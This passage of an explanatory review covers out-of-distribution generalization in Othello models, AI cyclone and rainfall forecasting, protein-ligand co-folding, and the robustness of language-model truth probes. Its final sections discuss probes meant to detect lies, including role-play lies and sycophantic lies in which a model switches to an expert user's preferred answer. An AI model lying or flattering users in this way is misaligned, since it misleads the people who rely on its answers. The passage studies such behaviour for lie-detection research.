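A version of the test for the board game Othello suggests what a network may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. They then labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples. They scored the predictions on other positions for how well the networks treated two games that reached the same board alike and how well they told different boards apart, with 1 as a perfect score on each. Learning to predict moves had improved the first score for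 four of the five types but worsened the second for all five. For a recurrent network, the first rose from 0.23 to 0.63 and the second fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, the result often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the right set of legal moves. That set matters in every game, so it is not a spurious feature. Knowing it was enough for the training task, but not for a new question such as which player has more pieces.

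The missing information may have been in the representations before these tests, because fine-tuning can distort existing features. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because an ordinary probe cannot show which information a network uses when it learns something new. Models that did better on their test also learned new tasks about the Othello board more easily, so the test has some practical value.

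Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues did recover the law of gravitation, by modifying the architecture of a network trained on orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the transformer's failure and describes the reason as still unclear.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from the training data of a network called FourCastNet but, unlike in the orbit experiment, kept the task the same. FourCastNet predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input to forecast further. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

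Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers removed every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed 25% of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

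The control forecast these storms about as well as a model trained on all the data, though both somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms did much worse. When a forecast began while a storm was still weak, this version predicted some strengthening on the first day, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after a storm had passed the threshold, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of its forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the other two versions fell below 970 hPa.

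All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms. A forecaster who checked only these standard scores could not have known that the model would predict a moderate storm when the real one was Category 5.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. They predicted strengthening for every storm tested, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the one trained on all the data.

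Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Even the version without strong tropical cyclones had trained on many storms with pressures below 988 hPa at higher latitudes. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The model therefore needed examples of low pressure in storms that work the same way as tropical cyclones.

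None of this means that FourCastNet had learned the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push from the pressure difference in a cyclone should roughly balance the outward effects of rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravity and $f$ the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5 storms obey this balance. In the forecasts, it failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre even when the model had trained on all the data. A model can thus forecast a storm's strength well while breaking a basic physical relationship, and the broken relationship does not explain why the model without strong storms did worse.

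Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two AI weather models predicted rainfall in a real event above the highest value for that region in their training data. In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the surrounding area. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted only about 25 mm.

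The researchers distinguish two possible explanations: extrapolation, where a model learns from weaker storms in the same place, and what they call translocation, where it learns from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong. To test these, they fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

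This is good evidence that the forecast depended on data from other places, but weaker evidence that the model could not extrapolate. Fine-tuning withheld examples of heavy rain, but it also taught the model that such storms produce less rain than they do. The cyclone experiment tests extrapolation better because it removed the strong storms instead of altering them.

Weather models can underpredict extreme rainfall even when their training data included heavier storms. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain, GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data contained similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the rarity of such events and part to smoothing, the models' tendency to reproduce fine detail poorly. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose to 44 mm when it started one day ahead instead of five, which suggests that smoothing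 caused much of its error there.

Other recent results are also encouraging. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) presents a cyclone model trained only on Western North Pacific storms. Its developers report that it works in five other basins for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on ordinary weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. Its developers report that it predicts storm strength better than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system, by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. These studies show that AI models can forecast dangerous storms well, but they do not contradict the extrapolation result, because none of them retrained a model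 without strong storms.

### Binding sites that can no longer bind

Drug researchers use neural networks to predict how a small molecule (a ligand) attaches to a protein. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such models respond correctly when the causes of binding are removed.

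They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the protein help hold it in a pocket. They tried three ways of replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and separately changed ATP itself. They gave each altered pair of protein and molecule to four models, and ran physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP or its altered version was to stay bound.

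| Change | Chance of staying bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All placed ATP in the pocket |
| Amino acids replaced by glycine, the smallest one | 42% | All kept ATP in the pocket |
| Replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP fully inside, and the others adapted only partly |
| Replaced by amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket |
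| ATP's negative groups replaced by three positive ones | 0% | AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out, and the others hardly moved it |

The glycine test is weak evidence against the models, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. The other changes provide stronger evidence. Some of the predicted structures contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

The models might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data, but three of the four did much the same with MEK1 and its ligand, a pair that was not. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes, using the same three pocket changes. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% still put the ligand in its original position after the changes. AlphaFold3 therefore changed its predictions in a substantial share of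 cases, but its confidence did not reliably indicate which ones.

The models responded better when Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which weaken its binding to the protein. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket as the number of groups increased, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first one. Masters and colleagues treat this as the expected response, but in their simulation glucose was still bound 81% of the time with one added group and 6% with two. Chai-1 therefore probably responded too strongly to the first group.

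They suggest that the models ignored so many changes to the protein because most of these models also use the sequences and structures of related proteins. Altering a few amino acids probably does not change which relatives a database search returns, so much of the input stays the same. Relatives are a good guide to where a natural protein's ligand binds, but not to whether it still binds after someone has destroyed the pocket.

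Some of the changes did affect the models' predictions. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 wrongly left ATP in one altered pocket, its usual binding site, but they fitted it neatly against a newly introduced amino acid. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, and they train on experimental structures that mostly show ligands that bind, so they get little guidance on what to do with one that does not.

### Comparing what was held out

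| Test | What the training data lacked | Most likely explanation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coins away from the right-hand end | Spurious feature: direction predicted reward as well as the coin did |
| Orbits | Any task that required forces | The training task did not require the law |
| Cyclones, all strong ones removed | Tropical pressures below 988 hPa | Extrapolation failure |
| Cyclones, one basin removed | Strong storms in that basin | Partial success: similar storms elsewhere helped |
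| Dubai rain | More than 33 mm in that area | Success for two of three models, for the same reason |
| Binding sites | Proteins with a deliberately destroyed pocket | Probably a spurious feature, perhaps with some extrapolation failure |

The cyclone result could in principle be a spurious-feature failure too. In the altered training data, pressure in the tropics never fell below 988 hPa, so the model might have used location as a cue and learned not to predict lower pressures there. The single-basin experiments count against the simplest version of this explanation. If the model had learned a separate limit for each ocean, it should have failed in the basin without strong storms, but it predicted many storms there that were far stronger than any it had seen in that basin.

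The binding-site result is harder to classify, because the altered proteins are unlike natural ones and the usual cue also points to the wrong answer. Running the same models without information from related proteins would help separate these explanations. If the models then placed the ligand outside the destroyed pockets, that information would be the likely cause of the original error. If they still placed it inside, either they rely on another cue, such as the rest of the protein's sequence, or they have not learned enough about the forces between atoms to handle such a pocket.

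## Language models: whether true and false stay separable when wording changes

A language model is a neural network trained on large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Any fact has many possible wordings, and the training text contains only some of them. If a model gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another, the cause could be a representation failure or a readout failure, as with images.

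### How answers change with wording

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions in two ways and gave them to 23 models. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to medicine, the synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and the new structures by 1.6.

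Gemma 3 27B lost 9.5 points when synonyms were substituted and Gemma 3 1B lost only 2.7, but the small model started much closer to guessing. It scored 38.8% on the original questions, and guessing scores 25%. The four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion weights, all lost between 18% and 20% of their lead over guessing. This pattern would appear if the synonyms had made nearly a fifth of the questions unanswerable. Some questions did become harder for anyone, such as one in which "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of a theory in psychology, became "Ladder of necessities". But bad synonyms cannot explain everything, because the largest Qwen3 model lost 16% of its lead and the smallest lost 24%.

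*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions than on the originals, although the models' ranking changed little.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, checked more carefully that their alterations preserved each question's meaning. A language model judged samples of every alteration, and three experts also judged samples of the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of cases judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost to the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

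| Model | Typos, split words and similar | Stray characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm except to GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but hardly made it more robust. Its average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

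Some of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, kept the questions the same and varied the instructions and answer format across 12 templates. A common scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Under this method, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of its scores across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

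Individual answers can still change when the average score is stable. When people marked the answers to a sample of questions from six tests, only 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates. The losses from synonyms and typos are also hard to attribute to rigid scoring, because the answer format stayed the same.

### Training a new probe on the altered text

Haller and colleagues asked whether the representations are at fault. One way to check is to train a probe to separate true from false statements in ordinary text and then test it on altered text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), such a probe scored AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. But as in the cow and camel example, the low scores may come from the old probe rather than the representations.

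Haller and colleagues therefore trained a fresh probe for every alteration:

1. Take statements labelled true or false and alter all of them in the same way, for example by adding three typos to each.
2. Run them through the language model and record the representation at each statement's last token.
3. Train a probe on five-sixths of the altered statements and test it on the rest. Repeat this until every statement has served as test data.
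4. Do the same for each of the other alterations and compare the AUCs.

The logic is the same as in retraining the readout of an image classifier.

The researchers added one to five typos per statement, or inserted stray punctuation at intervals ranging from 25 characters to 5. They also rearranged statements into the word order of Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated them, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so the labels have to be swapped.

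The researchers used four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA consist of questions, so the researchers joined each question to one of its possible answers, right or wrong. OpenBookQA's questions often need some reasoning, and TruthfulQA's cover common misconceptions. The ten models came from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo 2 families and had from 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

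They measured separability in three ways. One was a linear probe and another a small neural network, which can also find non-linear patterns. The third, P(True), involves no training. The researchers showed the model six solved examples, then asked whether a statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. P(True) therefore measures the model's own answer, not what a new readout could extract from its representation.

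### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

To put all the alterations on one scale, the researchers needed to measure how unlike the training text each one was. Most developers do not publish their training text, so they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a statement of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left\{-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(u_i\mid u_{<i})\right\},$$

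where $P_\theta(u_i\mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $u_i$ after reading the earlier ones. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 1/10,000, the perplexity rises to about 20.

OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Haller and colleagues could check perplexity against it by counting how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurs there. Across 12 versions of True-False, the logarithm of the average count correlated with perplexity at −0.69, which means the two measures share about half of their variation. Separability declined for OLMo whichever measure the researchers used.

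To measure robustness, they fitted a straight line to the results for each model and dataset:

$$\text{AUC}\approx\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{average perplexity}.$$

A slope $\beta$ near zero means that making the text stranger has little effect on how separable true and false statements are, while a steep negative slope means they quickly become harder to tell apart.

### How separability declined

On the original True-False statements, the two trained probes and P(True) all had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for P(True). The table gives slopes for the non-linear probe on six of the ten models.

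| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, had the steepest decline on every dataset, but the sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, yet an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1. If the slopes depend on the units of perplexity, the same fall in AUC gives a steeper slope when perplexity rises less. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 is twice as steep over a rise of 20 in perplexity as over a rise of 40. Larger models usually predict text better, so this could account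 for some of the difference.

The flat slopes of the Gemma models are ambiguous too, because a probe that never worked would also produce a flat slope. With Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe had a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which probably means its AUC was stuck at one value, such as 0.5. The researchers similarly left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC was only 0.59 before any alteration. The decline is therefore well supported for the larger Llama models and for OLMo, but not for Gemma.

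A model's correct answer to a question in its standard wording is no evidence that true and false will stay separable when the wording changes. To test whether a model has more robust representations of facts that it reliably knows, the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in a standard test. AUC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it declined at least as fast. The slope for the non-linear probe was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set, and for P(True) the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59.

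### Familiar topics, translation and negation

Topics that were initially more familiar did not hold up better. High-school world history had a lower initial perplexity than sociology (8.5 against 16.0) and slightly better initial separability, but its separability fell more steeply (a slope of −2.04, compared with −0.57). Haller and colleagues infer that adding more training text may not be enough to make knowledge robust. However, the world history items were more than ten times as long, and long passages tend to have low perplexity because the earlier sentences help to predict the later ones. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about how much it helps to have more training text on a topic.

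Translation into French and Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, but it lowered the AUC more than the other alterations did for a given change in perplexity. So perplexity does not capture everything that lowers the AUC. A model may be good at predicting French sentences but still connect them less well to facts it learned mostly in English.

Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUC of the trained probes. This may be weak evidence that the model handles negation, because all the statements in that test were negated. If the model ignored the word "not" and encoded "Paris is not in France" just like "Paris is in France", a new probe trained on negated statements could learn the reversed rule and score as well as before. P(True) cannot be reversed in this way, and its AUC fell.

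### Other reasons a fresh probe might fail

Some alterations may destroy information in a statement before the model receives it. A single wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", which can make a true statement false while its label stays the same. Checks by Romanou and colleagues suggest that this is rare in ordinary test questions, but a short statement about a city has fewer other words that reveal the intended meaning. Testing people on the same altered statements would show how much of the decline is unavoidable.

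The probes also read only the last token, which can change when the text is altered. The last word of "Paris is in France" settles whether the statement is true, but the last word of the Yoda version, "In France, Paris is", carries no such information by itself. A language model can use its representations of all the earlier tokens when it answers, so the distinction between true and false might be present elsewhere in the sentence. The choice of layer may matter too. Haller and colleagues tried several layers of each network, chose the one that worked best on the original text and used it for all the altered versions, even if another layer would have suited those better.

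The paper's own results for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that the non-linear probe missed something. On True-False, the probe's slope was −1.53, while P(True)'s was only −0.37, and P(True) also declined more slowly on the other three datasets. These comparisons use the same model and texts, so the units of perplexity cannot explain the differences. The model computes its answers from its internal representations, so if those answers still distinguish true from false when the probe no longer can, the representations must contain information that the probe did not find. The six solved examples may also have helped P(True).

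The study is good evidence that truth becomes harder to read from one position in these models as the text becomes less familiar, but weaker evidence that the models have lost the knowledge itself. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the alterations to make text unfamiliar, not to imitate users. People outside the companies cannot repeat the experiment on closed models such as GPT-5, because training a probe requires access to the network's internal activity.

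### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used more natural changes in wording. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam dataset, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers, or styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet talk. A textbook question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note style.

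They tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Prompts in every register ended with the same question about whether the answer was medically correct, and the probe read its last token. Using the same ending removes one of the problems with the earlier study.

In their main experiment, they trained a linear probe on the textbook versions and tested it on the other registers, using questions it had not seen. For comparison, they also trained fresh probes on each register separately. The table shows the average AUC over the four models.

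| Register | Average perplexity | Textbook probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Casual | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

The textbook probe lost an average of 0.095 in the other registers, and fresh probes lost about half as much. Part of the textbook probe's loss therefore came from the probe itself rather than from the representation, and for patients' language all of it did.

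Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction, the direction in the representation along which true and false statements differ, is largely robust to style. That is generous for the clinical notes, where the textbook probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing and the fresh probe lost about a third. Fresh probes did worse on the two registers with high perplexity, as Haller and colleagues would predict. The studies disagree mainly about the size of the loss. Casual language raised perplexity sixfold but lowered a fresh probe's score by only 0.05.

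The choice of layer could explain some of the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues normally chose the best layer for each register, whereas Haller and colleagues chose theirs using unaltered text. When Mishra and colleagues similarly chose the layer using textbook questions alone, the textbook probe's average loss rose from 0.095 to 0.160.

The rewriting may also be a weakness, because Claude wrote both the correct and the wrong versions. To check this, the researchers tested the textbook probe on 84 questions that patients had posted online. It scored 0.695 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.680 with Llama 3 8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 with the two smaller models. This check is partial because people wrote only the questions, and Claude again prepared the correct and wrong claims.

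Changing the source of the questions reduced probe performance much more than changing the medical specialty. A probe trained on seven specialties lost an average of just 0.031 AUC on eight others. The textbook probe lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, where its average AUC was only 0.561.

To find out what was different about MedMCQA, the researchers had Claude rewrite 100 of its questions as longer case descriptions like those in MedQA, leaving the answers unchanged. This made no difference (AUC 0.559). When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUC rose to 0.727. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the probe fails on MedMCQA because of how exam writers construct the wrong answers. But the improvement after rewriting could also mean that the probe partly detects how Claude words a wrong answer. If so, some of its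 apparent robustness to style would come from a spurious feature that all four registers share.

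## Language models: whether a truth probe trained on one kind of text works on another

A truth probe would be most useful where nobody can check a model's statements directly. But researchers can train one only on statements they can label, so it has to work on text unlike its training text. Mishra and colleagues tested this with medical questions in different styles. Other researchers have varied the statements' grammar, the kind of fact, or the model's reason for lying.

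### Building a linear truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They ran each statement through a LLaMA-2 model and recorded its representation $x$ at the full stop. If $\mu^+$ is the average representation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones, the truth direction and a statement's score are

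$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad \text{score}(x)=\theta\cdot(x-m),$$

where $m$ is the average over all the statements. A positive score means "true". Suppose the representation has just two numbers, and that true statements average (3, 1) and an equal number of false ones average (1, 0). The direction is then (2, 1) and $m$ is (2, 0.5). A new statement at (2.8, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.3, so the probe classifies it as true.

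Marks and Tegmark claim that large enough models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones, even when the statements are very different. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

A truth probe might instead detect how probable the text is. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model gave the text was 0.85, but for negated statements it was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on datasets like the negated statements, so they had not found the same direction as the truth probes.

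The researchers also added $\theta$ to the representations of false statements and asked the 13-billion-weight model whether the statements were true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as with real truths, the effect was 0.85. This suggests that the model uses the direction. But a direction trained on probable text, which was a poor guide to truth, still had an effect of 0.70, so the test is not very specific to truth.

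*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why learning to predict text might produce a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near false ones, a model that separates the two can predict the next words better. The paper's small one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

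### Probes that fail on the word "not"

Earlier in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes may track something that merely accompanies truth. They rebuilt an earlier type of truth probe, a small non-linear network, for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics and tested it on statements about another topic, with and without negation. The table gives the range of results over three layers.

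| Test topic | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after adding some negated statements to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probe had learned something that often led it to the wrong answer. The additional training data contained the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic. When the test topic was scientific facts, there were only 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones. This statistical skew may be why the extra data helped so little.

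Four statements are enough to show how a probe can confuse truth with another property.

| Statement | True | Affirmative wording | City and country match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | No |

In the first two statements, the true one is affirmative and the false one is negated, so a probe trained only on pairs like these could score 100% by detecting the word "not". In the last two, the affirmative statement is false and the negated one is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", could instead learn to detect whether the city and country match. Across all four statements, affirmative wording and a matching city and country each agree with truth only half the time.

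Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe trained with contrast-consistent search detected negation instead of truth. The method uses unlabeled pairs of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. A probe can meet these conditions by detecting either truth or negation. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not they were true, and its accuracy was 55%. The method includes a step meant to hide the grammatical form, but that step failed on these statements.

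### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that a general truth direction does exist, but that a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes it with another one. They modelled the representation of a statement as

$$x\approx m+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P .$$

Here $m$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. For statements about cities, $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the city and country match.

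The equation explains the failure. Between false and true affirmative statements, the representation moves by $2(t_G+t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them learns the direction $t_G+t_P$. Between false and true negated statements, it moves by $2(t_G-t_P)$. Whether the probe's score then rises or falls depends on

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2 .$$

If $t_P$ is the longer direction, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If the two directions are equally long, it cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. The table gives the scores when the directions are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2.

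| Statement | True | Score if $t_P$ is longer | Score if $t_G$ is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 3 | −3 |

Nothing in the affirmative statements shows which situation a researcher is in.

One can estimate both directions by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. In layer 12 of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUC of 0.98. A detector based on $t_G$ was 94% accurate on topics left out of training and also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

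The detector was also 94% accurate on role-play lies, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. An ordinary logistic-regression probe matched it on new topics (95%) but was only 79% accurate on these lies, so accuracy on new topics did not predict accuracy on role-play lies. The role-play test was small, with only 104 responses. One of the researchers sorted 208 responses by hand, and the test used those that were clearly truthful or clearly lies.

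### The direction depends on the layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of several models, whereas Bürger and colleagues had analysed one layer per model. The 2026 paper's main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 statements about the locations of cities, trained the probes on 70% of them, and then tested the probes on negated versions.

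From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

The lengths of the two directions account for this pattern. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional pattern as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar in a LLaMA-2 model, where the directions for affirmative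 and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

A probe with an AUC of 0 still separates true statements from false ones perfectly, because reversing its scores would give an AUC of 1. In the early layers, the model may represent whether a city and country go together but not yet whether the whole sentence is true.

Using a later layer did not fix the probes' failures on harder statements. One test used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on similar statements with only two cities had an AUC of 0.57, while one trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The two-city probe therefore missed information that was available. For arithmetic with three operations, even probes trained on that task did poorly. This could be a representation failure,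 but the probes were linear and read only the last token, so they may have missed information the model did represent. The researchers did not check how often the model itself could answer these questions.

The truth direction also depended on the prompt. For simple facts, adding "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the direction almost perpendicular, in some layers, to the one found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail on answers to questions.

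### Other kinds of truth and lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction or ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on. They transferred well among these five types but did not transfer to two kinds of lying.

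To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Some of these switches may not be lies, since an expert's opinion is evidence and the model may have revised its answer because of it. The researchers tried keeping only cases where the model's original answer was confident, and separately only cases where it was correct. Both filters gave similar results, but neither excludes such revisions.

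The researchers call the other kind expectation-inverted lying. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. Because the user expects falsehoods in this setup, the researchers labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

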